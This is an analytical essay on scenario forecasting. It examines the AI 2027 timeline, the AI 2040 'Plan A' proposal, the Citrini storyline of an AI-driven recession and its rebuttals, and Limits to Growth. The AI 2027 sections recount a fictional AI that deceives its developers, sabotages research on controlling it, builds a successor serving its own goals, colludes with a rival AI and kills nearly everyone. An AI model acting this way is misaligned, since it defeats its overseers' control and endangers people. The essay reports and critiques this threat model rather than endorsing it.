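Comparing games that differ in one condition is more useful than counting outcomes across all games. An organiser could give 20 groups the same AI crisis and tell half of them, chosen at random, that China is about to overtake the United States. If the groups told this seized the AI companies much more often than the others, that would be strong evidence that the rivalry affected their decisions, because the groups would otherwise differ only by chance. The experiment would not give the probability of a seizure in the real world, but it would test a link between rivalry and seizure that scenario builders usually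 have to guess.

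## AI 2027: one storyline about developers and governments

The AI Futures Project used its guesses about rivalry, and what it had learned from its games, to write *AI 2027*, a timeline of the near future published in April 2025. It begins with clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence, AI far better than the best human at every mental task, in December 2027. Millions of people have read it, including the American vice-president, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The project called it its best guess, but much of the plot depends on how two governments react to events that have never happened.

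### Writing the story

Eli Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the project. Thomas Larsen joined them later that year, Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again.

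Five forecasts accompany the story, covering computing power, timelines (when AI will automate coding), takeoff (how fast it will then improve), the goals AI systems will have, and the security of AI companies. In an August 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland said that the team made only some of these forecasts first and then fitted the story to them. Dean finished much of the work on computing power early, and the team copied the results into the story. For the AI's goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. But the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the events to 2028 or halving the speed of takeoff would have meant a lot of rewriting. Those two forecasts served mostly to explain the team's reasoning, although the takeoff forecast did affect the spacing of the milestones.

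The year in the title therefore came largely from Kokotajlo's judgement. When the work began, he thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was around 2031. The team kept 2027 because everyone still considered it one of the most likely single years for AGI to arrive, which is consistent with thinking it will probably arrive later.

To forecast takeoff, the team estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that time by the AI R&D uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their work. Lifland gave a rough example from memory. If people would need three years to get from an AI that automates coding to one that automates all AI research, and the first AI makes them five times as fast, the step takes about seven months, compared with five months in the story.

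Lifland also thinks that a fast takeoff is more likely if AI automates coding early. Early automation would suggest that the task took less computing power and fewer new ideas than people expected, so the remaining steps would probably take less too. Estimating the chances of early automation and a fast takeoff separately and then multiplying them would therefore understate the chance of both happening.

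### From automated coding to a vote

The main characters are two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its rival DeepCent in China, and their governments. OpenBrain, which has a clear lead, names its AI systems Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on.

| Date in the story | What happens | What this step assumes | Type of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster | Coding agents are useful for real research | Technical |
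| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research | Its leader decides that companies short of chips cannot keep up alone | Political |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | OpenBrain cannot keep out a foreign state, and China's leaders choose to strike | Both |
| February 2027 | The United States puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and launches cyberattacks on DeepCent | The president answers the theft by racing harder | Political |
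| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding | Researchers find better ways for AI to remember and learn | Technical |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher and is willing to deceive OpenBrain | Training rewards success at tasks more than honesty | Technical |
| Soon afterwards | A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down | The warning signs reach people who can act on them | Political |

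In the story, bottlenecks limit how much AI speeds up research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but research on algorithms goes only four times as fast as it would without AI. By September, AI makes it 50 times as fast, and only a shortage of computing power for experiments keeps it from going faster.

The team had more evidence for the early technical steps than for anything later. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test results. From 2027, AI speeds up its own development, so those trends no longer hold, as the writers themselves point out. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, they describe April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They considered major government intervention unlikely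 before an AI could do the work of a research engineer. They were presumably thinking of the United States, because in their story China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026.

### Governments that could have stopped it

AI 2027 includes several potential offsetting responses to the race, but each is too weak to slow it. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors ask for regulation to hold it back, but the president already supports the company. Only a quarter of Americans approve of OpenBrain, and the government placates the public with job training and unemployment insurance. China, afraid of losing, proposes an arms control treaty, but American diplomats show no interest.

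Each failure is believable, but the story depends on all three. If each response had a 70 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail only 34 per cent of the time. They are probably not independent, though. A president who is terrified of losing to China has a reason to reject regulation, ignore the polls and turn down a treaty, so this fear could make all three failures likely together. The plot would then be about as plausible as the fear, which can't be estimated from a trend in computing power.

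A different speed of AI progress would change the political events in the storyline as well as their dates. AI 2027 says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long, or happen up to five times as fast. If it took five years, there would be a presidential election and Congress could hold hearings and pass laws, whereas if it took ten weeks, the committee might never meet.

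By the time of the vote, OpenBrain's staff have seen signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research on controlling AI. The company decides to continue anyway, so an employee quits and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. DeepCent is only a few months behind, thanks to the stolen weights. The committee has to choose between the dangers of keeping an AI it cannot trust and losing to China.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, if the committee votes to race, Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. Companies and officials come to depend on these systems because their advice is so good. By 2028 robots are building factories that make more robots, and the American and Chinese AIs have negotiated a peace that secretly serves them both. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. If the committee votes to slow down, the government pools the country's computing power and brings in outside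 researchers. They switch to a design whose reasoning people can read, and eventually build a superintelligence that obeys a small group of officials and OpenBrain executives.

For the hopeful ending to happen, the committee must vote to slow down, and a few months' delay must be long enough to make the AI safe. If the vote had a 50 per cent chance of going that way, and the delay then had a 40 per cent chance of being long enough, the ending would have a 20 per cent chance. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for some time to write an ending in which humanity gets a longer delay, but could not find one with realistic geopolitics. He considers this a useful result. It is some evidence that a longer delay would be difficult to achieve, though not strong evidence, since it rests on four people's failure to imagine one.

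### Details the writers did not believe

The writers knew that many details were unlikely, including the AI's exact goal, which Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. In the story, the AI values knowledge, influence and other things that are useful for almost any purpose as ends in themselves. The plot would work with many other goals, as long as they conflicted with human interests.

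The broader assumption that the AI would turn against its makers at all matters far more. The team had no model of this comparable to its models of timelines and takeoff. Lifland said that misalignment (an AI having goals its developers did not intend) was the team's median view when it started, that such views are hard to change, and that he was "generally confused" about how likely AI was to turn out safe. The killing in 2030 is also doubtful, since he gives a less than 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, partly because keeping them alive would require so little of it.

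*AI 2027* has a single leading company because OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024, and the team assumed that one company would stay in front. The race looked closer by the time they were preparing to publish, but they left the story as it was because the change would have affected every chapter. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the assumption of a clear leader, and two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027.

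Replacing one company with three close competitors would affect several later links in the storyline, and it's hard to know whether the outcome would be better or worse. Lifland thought companies might release their best systems sooner, so the public would be better informed. No single company could easily seize power, but all of them would have less time for safety. The government might also pick a favourite and help it crush the others.

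### Is the path too smooth?

AI progress meets few obstacles in AI 2027, despite the story's dramatic events. OpenBrain reaches its four main milestones in March, August, November and December 2027. The cyberattacks do no serious, immediate damage to DeepCent, and the tension over Taiwan does not cut off the supply of chips. In reality, a large training run might fail, investors might lose patience, or a war might destroy chip factories. An unexpected discovery could also bring the milestones forward.

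The writers can fairly reply that a forecast should show the best guess, and that nobody knows which setback to include. Lifland partly accepted the criticism when he said they should perhaps have included more drastic events. But adding random shocks would not fully answer it. A one-year delay would change who has stolen what, how far ahead OpenBrain is and perhaps who is president, so the writers would have to reconsider every later decision.

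### Criticism of the 2027 date

The timelines forecast drew the most technical criticism, including a detailed attack by the pseudonymous blogger titotal. The team had started from measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length had recently been doubling about every four months. The question was whether later doublings would take the same amount of time or less.

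A small difference here has enormous effects. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today and the first doubling takes four months:

| Each later doubling | Task length after three years | When task length becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the same time | 512 hours, about three months of full-time work | Never |
| Is 5% shorter than the last | About 3,200 hours, or 19 months of work | After 6 years and 8 months |
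| Is 10% shorter than the last | About 3.8 million hours, or 1,900 years of work | After 3 years and 4 months |

In the last two rows the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time. Lifland defends this shape because an AI that is better than people at planning and correcting mistakes should be able to handle a task of any length. He told AXRP that the original model gave a 45 per cent chance to steady doublings, 45 per cent to shrinking ones and 10 per cent to growth that slows down. The team set the rate of shrinkage at about 10 per cent because it seemed "roughly reasonable", and did not allow for uncertainty about it. (Their model measured progress by computing power and better algorithms, so the table, which uses calendar time, is a simplification.)

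Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and get 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland replied that this was "an unavoidable problem" until people agree on which trend to extend and how capable an AI must be to automate coding. So the data are consistent with a wide range of dates, and the choice of a precise one depends mostly on the forecaster's judgment.

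The model also linked two drivers incorrectly, which exaggerated how much early AI would speed up later AI. The team assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. If each new improvement takes twice as much work as before, AI that doubles researchers' output only keeps progress at its old pace. Lifland credits another critic, Peter Johnson, with helping him see problems in the model before titotal wrote about it.

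He accepted some of titotal's objections and changed the model, but he rejected the view that such forecasting has little value. By July 2025 the AI Futures Project had pushed its median date for automated coding later by a year and a half. The team had used the model mostly to explain a date it already had, so correcting the model removed part of the case for 2027 but did not change the story.

### Would defences improve too?

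In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sets the story's dates aside and questions its ending. He argues that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. But scientists in the story have cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and he thinks a civilisation that can do this should also be much harder to kill with a disease.

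He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne infection by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. He makes similar arguments about computer security, where software makers could use AI to find their own bugs before an attacker does, and about propaganda, where people could have a personal AI to warn them of manipulation. The defences need not be perfect, because an AI that already held a strong position might not risk an attack that had a high chance of partly failing.

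Buterin names three conditions for this. The leading AI must not control everyone's physical security, be able to disable all defences at once by hacking, or control so much of what people read that nobody bothers to defend themselves. In the race ending, though, AI systems already advise governments and run the factories by the time of the attack. In Lifland's view, humanity has lost by the end of 2027, long before anyone could install the new defences. His comment is relevant to the first condition, although he was describing the story and not answering Buterin.

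The chances of Buterin's defenders depend largely on whether the second-best AI is nearly as good as the best and stays on humanity's side. Even a one-month lead could be decisive if AI has made research on algorithms 50 times as fast, because the leader would make more than four years' worth of ordinary progress in that month. And if companies train their systems in similar ways, the same flaw might turn all of them against people. Lifland said he was quite uncertain how closely the safety of one company's AI is correlated with that of another's. Adding more AI systems would not help much if the correlation is strong, but the defenders have a real chance if it is weak.

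Buterin calls his arguments speculative and admits that they are stronger if superintelligence comes later. He agrees that slowing down would be good, but his arguments lead him to think that a race to put one trusted American company far ahead could be dangerous, because nobody could resist its AI if it turned out to be hostile.

### Vividness and evidence

Some readers may have believed the story because it was vivid. Lifland said the team chose to write a scenario partly because it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. The title also drew attention to a single year, and in November 2025 the Project added a note that 2027 had been the most likely year, not the median.

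The writers' best defence is that a concrete story is much easier to criticise than a vague warning, because a critic can say which event would not happen and why. The AI Futures Project offered $100 for each error that readers found and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. An equally detailed rival story could also counteract people's tendency, found in experiments, to give too much weight to an outcome they have just seen described. But Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternatives appeared. Most readers therefore saw two endings by the same writers and no equally detailed account in which, say, progress stalled or Congress took control.

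### Testing policies with stories

After *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project proposed using the same method to scrutinize AI policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) calls on people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes things better, and to ask at each step what happens next and whether everyone involved is still following their own incentives.

One example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In the world of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI that it cannot trust and DeepCent is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would have little influence on what OpenBrain does next, because the company and its government fear losing the race more. The Project accepts that the law might still help in a world where criminals misusing AI are the main danger. Comparing the two worlds would at least show supporters and critics of the law that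 they disagree about which future is more likely.

The team also found a fault in its own plans. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had automated coding, then realised that neither could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The team therefore added, earlier in the story, an emergency programme to develop it. This shows how writing out the order of events can reveal a missing step, but it is one example, chosen by the method's inventors.

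They acknowledge that passing the test proves little. They compare the test to asking a builder for a blueprint, which helps rule out bad bids but does not guarantee a good house. They also warn that writers can become too confident in a story because they have imagined it thoroughly, and they say a policy should work in many plausible futures. If the same team chooses both the policy and the story, it can unintentionally make the test easy.

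One reader objected that it makes little sense to ask whether leaders follow their incentives when some act on ego or whim. Someone replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that a plan may rely on a president behaving irrationally, as long as its authors explain why he probably will.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own proposal as a story, *AI 2040*. The story is "a recommendation, not a prediction", but it includes a forecast that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. In the story, the two governments delay it until 2040.

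*Plan A* combines several measures that would be of little use separately. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, both governments declare how much computing power they have and where it is, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Data centres can probably keep running existing models while inspectors check that nobody is training a new one. Companies then have to develop AI at a pace the governments have agreed. Larsen told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the work should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

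The choices support one another. A country has more reason to slow down if it can see that its rival has done the same, and inspections are more useful if each side has declared its data centres. This dependence also makes the plan fragile, because if inspections fail, both governments have a reason to start racing again. If the agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance falls to about 35 per cent. The yearly risk might fall as the two sides come to trust each other, or rise as AI becomes more valuable and a secret project more tempting.

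The planners reject a permanent ban for similar reasons. They expect that the ban would eventually fail, perhaps when relations between the two countries were worse, and that the risk of someone building superintelligence in secret would grow the longer the ban lasted.

Slowing down would still transform the economy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s in the AI Futures Project's plan, which includes a "Citizen's Dividend" that gives people a share of the new wealth. The state stays solvent and people keep an income despite mass job losses, but only because the government has found a way to collect and distribute money that no longer comes from wages.

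In a long comment below the Project's announcement, a reader doubts that leaders will accept the writers' view of superintelligence by 2028, and asks why the story leaves out a US government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argues that the president might already have the legal powers to do it, the companies are unpopular, and candidates would be competing to offer the simplest answer to public fear. The reader also thinks that a government would make a deal with China only if it was worried about AI, and that a government that worried would be very unlikely to leave such a dangerous technology in private hands.

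The objection does not refute *Plan A* as a recommendation, because a plan can be good even if governments are unlikely to follow it. But the objection may describe what would happen if they tried. The beliefs that would lead a president to sign the agreement could also lead him to seize the companies. *Plan A* would then have to show that the plan still works when the government that enforces the limits also owns the AI.

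## The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis: an economic storyline

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published the storyline that became known as *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on 22 February 2026 with Alap Shah, an investor who had suggested the idea. In it, the economy breaks down while the American government is still arguing about how to replace the wages that people lose, which it manages to do in *AI 2040*.

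The main text, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In it, American unemployment has just reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 per cent from its peak in October 2026. The writers call this "a scenario, not a prediction". They wanted to explore a possibility they thought others had neglected, and they were certain that some of it would not happen.

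### From layoffs to bad loans

The crisis starts in the software industry. By 2026, AI agents write code so well that companies can threaten to build their own software instead of renewing contracts, and software firms have to cut their prices. These firms also charge per user, so a client that lays off 15 per cent of its staff also cancels 15 per cent of its licences. The software firms respond by laying off their own staff and spending the savings on AI. Other companies with many office workers do the same, and at first their profits and share prices rise.

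By early 2027 consumers have agents too. The agents compare every price, renegotiate subscriptions and avoid card fees, which ruins businesses that relied on customers' impatience or habit. Laid-off office workers take worse jobs and push down wages there. One product manager goes from $180,000 a year at a software company to $45,000 driving for Uber. People who still have jobs save more in case they are laid off too, and by the second quarter of 2027 the country is in recession.

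The losses then spread to lenders. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, has grown to more than $2.5 trillion, and much of it has paid for takeovers of software companies whose customers were expected to keep renewing their subscriptions. These companies begin to default. The funds' investors cannot withdraw early, so the funds should be able to wait for a recovery. But the fund managers have also bought life insurers and put policyholders' savings into the same loans. When regulators demand more capital against those loans, the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market. Share prices crash in November 2027.

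By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco are 11 per cent lower than a year before, and borrowers with excellent credit records are falling behind on their mortgages. Share prices have already fallen 38 per cent, although defaults are still well below their 2008 level. Citrini Research expects the fall to approach 57 per cent if a full mortgage crisis follows. Federal revenue is 12 per cent below the official forecast because it comes mostly from taxes on wages. Politicians are debating payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing but cannot agree.

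The causes given for some of these numbers are too small to produce them. White-collar workers account for half of employment in the storyline and about three quarters of discretionary spending. If 2 per cent of them lost their jobs and stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by about 1.5 per cent, yet Citrini Research puts the drop at 3 to 4 per cent. The rest has to come from people who still have jobs but spend less out of fear, or from layoffs that mostly hit the biggest spenders. Both happen in the storyline, but nobody has measured either effect for job losses caused by AI.

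### The fall in share prices

The essay appeared on a Sunday, and on Monday the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 800 points. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) said the essay had fuelled a selloff. A day later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said more cautiously that the dip "may have been" partly caused by a work of fiction.

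In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman points out that investors had other news to react to that week: the Supreme Court had just ruled President Trump's tariffs illegal, Trump had replaced them with new ones, and people feared an American attack on Iran. Krugman thought "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" might have played a role. He later said in *Talking with Barry Ritholtz* that he did not know whether it had.

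Which shares fell is better evidence that the essay had an effect than how far they fell. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, notes that many of them belonged to companies the essay had named, including DoorDash, a food delivery firm. He doubts that analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had never thought about AI before, and suspects that the essay frightened traders into selling shares in the companies it named. A good way to check would be to compare those companies' share prices with those of similar companies that the essay left out. Even a clear effect on prices would only show that traders reacted to the story.

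### Where the lost wages go

Citrini Research gives the example of a company that cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Half of the $30 million its workers lose goes to AI suppliers, and the company can keep the other half as profit or use it to cut prices.

Total demand falls only if the people who receive this money buy less with it than the workers did. Suppose the workers spent 90 per cent of their wages, so their purchases fall by $27 million, and company owners spend 40 per cent of any extra income. The table covers only the first round of effects and leaves out existing taxes, unemployment benefits and new jobs. It measures purchases at the old prices, so a price cut does not itself count as a fall in demand.

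| What happens to the $30 million | New purchases | Change in demand |
|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to the owners of the company and its AI suppliers | $12 million | −$15 million |
| AI suppliers spend their half on data centres, and the company's owners keep the rest | $21 million | −$6 million |
| The same, but the government takes $12 million from the company's owners and gives it to the laid-off workers | $27 million | None |
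| AI suppliers spend their half on data centres, and the company cuts prices by $15 million, of which customers spend 90 per cent on other things | $28.5 million | +$1.5 million |

In the first two cases, demand falls because owners save more than workers do. Lower interest rates would encourage other businesses to borrow those savings and invest them. In the storyline, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent, but investment outside AI does not make up for the lost demand.

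Krugman expects something like the last case. He accepts that people hurt by AI will spend less, but argues that if AI makes the economy much more productive, prices will fall and everyone else can buy more. He could not think of a case in which technology caused a general crisis by destroying an industry. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing one, and the technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended. His dispute with Citrini Research is therefore about an interaction, the effect of job losses on total demand. He also thinks the firm exaggerates how much AI will disrupt businesses, but says he could be persuaded otherwise.

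He makes an exception for cases where the people and firms that lose out have large debts, because they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners raise theirs. If the laid-off workers also have to pay back $5 million that they would otherwise have spent, their purchases fall by $32 million, and the small gain in the last row becomes a loss of $3.5 million. Lower prices help less in this case, because a mortgage payment stays the same when prices and wages fall.

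Krugman says there is no evidence that the losers are so indebted. Much of the storyline is about this kind of debt, so his exception deserves a closer look. Software companies bought with borrowed money fit it well. The mortgages fit it less well, because the borrowers in the storyline put down 20 per cent. If their home loses 11 per cent of its value, its price still covers the loan, so a household that can no longer pay could usually sell.

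Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also warns that demand could weaken, because workers who benefit from AI may save more of their earnings than displaced workers did, and their extra spending may only partly replace what displaced workers stop spending.

### Can output rise while demand collapses?

Two days after the essay appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). It argues that measured output can't rise while total demand collapses, because in the national accounts everything a country produces is matched by consumption, investment, government spending or net exports.

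This is a good objection to what Citrini Research calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates through the economy. The objection does not rule out the storyline's recession, in which output falls along with demand. Productivity can rise even in a recession, since if output falls by 2 per cent and hours worked fall by 6 per cent, output per hour rises by about 4 per cent. But Citrini Research also writes of 2028 that "the output is still there", which is hard to reconcile with a recession.

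In the storyline, workers' share of national income falls from 56 to 46 per cent. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, argues that the ten percentage points that workers lose go to owners of capital, who consume or invest them. He points to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on data centres.

He is right that the income does not disappear, but data centres could absorb only part of it. Flight puts AI investment in early 2026 at $650 billion, or 2 per cent of American output, so the lost labour income, ten points of output, is more than $3 trillion a year. The largest cloud companies in the storyline spend at most $800 billion a year on data centres. Even if all of that were new spending on American goods, it would replace only about a quarter of the lost income. Some of it would pay for chips made in Taiwan, one of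 the few economies that does well in the storyline. To replace the rest, owners would have to consume much more or invest in something besides AI.

### A loop with "no natural brake"

Citrini Research describes a loop in which AI improves, companies lay off workers, the workers spend less, and companies with falling sales buy more AI to protect their profits. They say the loop has "no natural brake".

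A loop in which layoffs cause more layoffs can still have a small total effect. Suppose 100,000 layoffs lead to another 50,000, those lead to 25,000, and so on. The total never exceeds 200,000. If each round is 90 per cent as large as the one before, the total approaches a million. Layoffs keep growing only if each round is larger than the last, and even then they stop when companies have nobody left to replace. Citrini Research doesn't estimate how large each round would be relative to the one before. Smith complains that without an explicit model, readers cannot see why the economy crashes.

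"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" answers one obvious objection, that companies with falling sales could not afford more AI. The company in its example pays for AI with money saved on wages, so its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. Individual companies could therefore keep buying AI well into a recession.

Flight thinks that replacing office workers on a large scale would require vastly more computing power, and that the extra demand would raise its price. Companies would then stop replacing people at tasks where AI costs more than a person. How soon this happens depends on the starting price of AI, which differs greatly between two examples in the storyline. In the example of the company, $15 million of extra AI replaces $30 million in wages, so the saving disappears if the price of AI doubles. In the other, an AI agent does the work of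 the $180,000-a-year product manager for $200 a month, and its price would have to rise 75-fold to match her salary. Neither Flight nor Citrini Research estimates how much computing a typical office job would need.

A shortage of credit could also slow the loop. According to Liberty Street Economics, the major AI companies paid for their investment almost entirely from past profits until late 2025, which protected them from trouble in credit markets. They no longer do, but in the storyline they keep spending while other borrowers default on private loans. If lenders stopped lending to the AI companies, they would build fewer data centres. That would slow the replacement of workers, but it would also remove spending that had partly made up for lost wages, so the recession could get worse before it got better.

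Share prices matter for the same reason. In a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, Bivens argues that AI spending is fragile and that stock-market wealth has so far supported demand more than AI investment has. A 38 per cent fall in share prices would make the owners of companies poorer just when demand depended on them spending their profits.

### Would every response have to fail?

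Flight concludes that AI can cause a lasting fall in demand only if five things happen together: adoption speeds up, AI replaces nearly all labour, the government does not respond with spending or tax changes, investment absorbs very little of the profits, and computing power grows without constraint. He argues that democracies would probably act before the worst happened.

He gives no probabilities. If the five conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. But rapid adoption, widespread replacement of workers and plentiful computing are closely linked, because the first two require the third. If those three happened together half the time, and the other two conditions still had independent even chances, the chance of all five would be 12.5 per cent.

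Two of the conditions are also stricter than they need to be, because demand can fall without near-total replacement of labour and despite a good deal of investment. In the second row of the table, demand falls by $6 million although the company keeps 70 per cent of its wage bill and its AI suppliers invest everything they receive.

The government's response also does not have to fail permanently for the storyline to hold. A delay of a year or two would be enough. Flight discusses a sustained slump, while the recession in the storyline is little more than a year old when the memo ends. Congress could pass a generous law in 2029 and both accounts would be right. Rapid job losses would put more pressure on politicians to act but would also give them less time.

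The pandemic is some evidence that they could act quickly. Citrini Research acknowledges that the American government then accepted deficits of 15 per cent, but argues that everyone expected the spending to be temporary, whereas workers replaced by AI might need support for much longer. This is a stronger reason to expect a fight over permanent payments than to expect no emergency payments at all. Smith thinks that if AI did crash the economy, "we know how to deal with it". He sees two ways this could happen, one of them a financial crisis set off by failing businesses, and considers neither very likely.

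Shah's comments after publication suggest that he agrees with Flight about what policy could do, but does not expect such policy to come about by itself. He told Bloomberg that governments should consider taxing the windfall gains from AI, and that rising unemployment would otherwise reduce consumption. He also described a milder case in which companies cut 5 per cent of white-collar workers. Those cuts would raise unemployment from 4.28 per cent, Flight's figure for early 2026, to about 6.7 per cent if none of the workers found other jobs. To reach 10.2 per cent through white-collar layoffs alone, companies would have to cut about one such worker in eight. They would have to cut even more if many of those laid off became drivers, as in the storyline, because those workers would no longer count as unemployed.

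Those drivers also matter to the argument about DoorDash. Smith says its profits come from its early start and its large network, which a coding agent cannot create, so copying the app is not enough. Asked a similar question in an interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2026), Shah pointed to existing smaller driver networks, which he expects to gain customers. He also expects displaced office workers to move into driving jobs. This would give new delivery firms more people to hire, but he did not explain how they would recruit enough of them without spending heavily on marketing.

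### What the figures for 2026 can test

Flight's strongest evidence is about the pace of adoption. He argues that companies take up a new technology slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they reach the least profitable uses, even if the technology keeps improving. In February 2026, there were 11 per cent more advertised jobs for software engineers than a year earlier. Surveys showed little change in the share of adults who used AI every day at work. Data centres were creating construction jobs, and a rapidly growing number of Americans were applying to start businesses.

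The job adverts are evidence against one early step of the storyline, in which AI starts causing layoffs in early 2026, with software companies among the first affected. The other figures are weaker evidence against it. Citrini Research wrote that "the negative feedback loops have not begun", and unemployment does not surge in 2026 in their storyline either. The survey also measures how many people use AI, not how much work AI does. If a company replaced ten employees with agents supervised by an eleventh, the number of daily users might not change.

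Krugman was more open to rapid change at work, partly because the policy analyst Mike Konczal had described how AI had transformed parts of his job. Such accounts show what AI can do for one worker, but not whether employers will hire fewer people as a result. Even layoffs can be hard to interpret. StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*, a summary of an interview with the founder of Citrini Research, mentions job cuts at the payments company Block, which may have been due to AI or to excessive hiring during the pandemic.

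Some evidence supports another early step, in which companies keep the gains from higher productivity. Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* reports that almost all productivity growth in the first three quarters of 2025 went into profit margins, while real wages grew little. The investment firm adds that tariffs were disrupting the economy at the time, that three quarters of data can mislead, and that strong productivity growth has usually come with rising wages and falling unemployment.

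For late 2026 the storyline contains several events that anyone can check:

- the S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 in October
- job openings fall below 5.5 million, 15 per cent fewer than a year earlier
- adverts for jobs in software, finance and consulting drop sharply in November and December, while those in construction and healthcare hold up
- the ten-year interest rate begins its fall from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent

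An ordinary slowdown could reduce job openings and interest rates even without AI. The split between office jobs and manual jobs would be stronger evidence of AI's effect, especially if the companies cutting staff were also buying the most AI. If these events don't happen by the dates given, that would count against the storyline's pace, but they could still happen later.

The storyline's recession and first wave of loan defaults come in 2027, so economists cannot use 2026 data to determine whether job losses on this scale would reduce total demand. Even if every event on the list happened on time, Krugman and Albrecht could still be right that other people's spending would replace the lost wages. To test that, economists would need to compare what displaced workers stopped buying after a large round of white-collar layoffs with what shareholders, AI companies and customers paying lower prices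 bought instead.

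## How past storylines compare with what happened

Most of the Citrini storyline takes place in 2027 and 2028, so it remains largely untested. Older storylines are easier to check. Two famous ones, from 1968 and 1972, describe a growing population that runs short of food or raw materials. Three later ones are about AI, and enough time has passed to check their early years. Most of these older storylines were more accurate about individual trends than about how people would react to them.

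### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with humanity's future. The team used a computer model called World3, in which population, industry, farming, raw materials and pollution affect one another. In "business as usual", the best known of the book's twelve scenarios, industry uses up the easily extracted raw materials. Extraction then takes up more and more of industry's capital, which leaves less for farming, health care and new factories, and eventually the population falls. Living standards stop rising around 2020 and collapse from about 2030. *The Limits to Growth* said only that growth would end before 2100 unless the world changed course, though critics have often claimed that it forecast the exhaustion of resources by 1990.

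In *Update to Limits to Growth*, Branderhorst (2020) compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model. The last column shows how many variables each scenario matched most closely. Scenarios could tie, and two variables didn't match any scenario well.

| Scenario | What it assumes | What happens | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Raw materials run short and society collapses | 4 |
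| Business as usual 2 | Twice as many raw materials | Pollution causes the collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | The same, with exceptionally fast technical progress | The rising cost of technology causes a milder decline | 7 |
| Stabilized world | The same, with new social priorities | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

Most of the model's values were within 20 per cent of the data. But its makers had last fitted it to data around 1990, and a model can stay close to slow-moving trends for decades just by continuing them. The four scenarios also barely diverge before 2020, so a good fit gives little indication of which outcome to expect.

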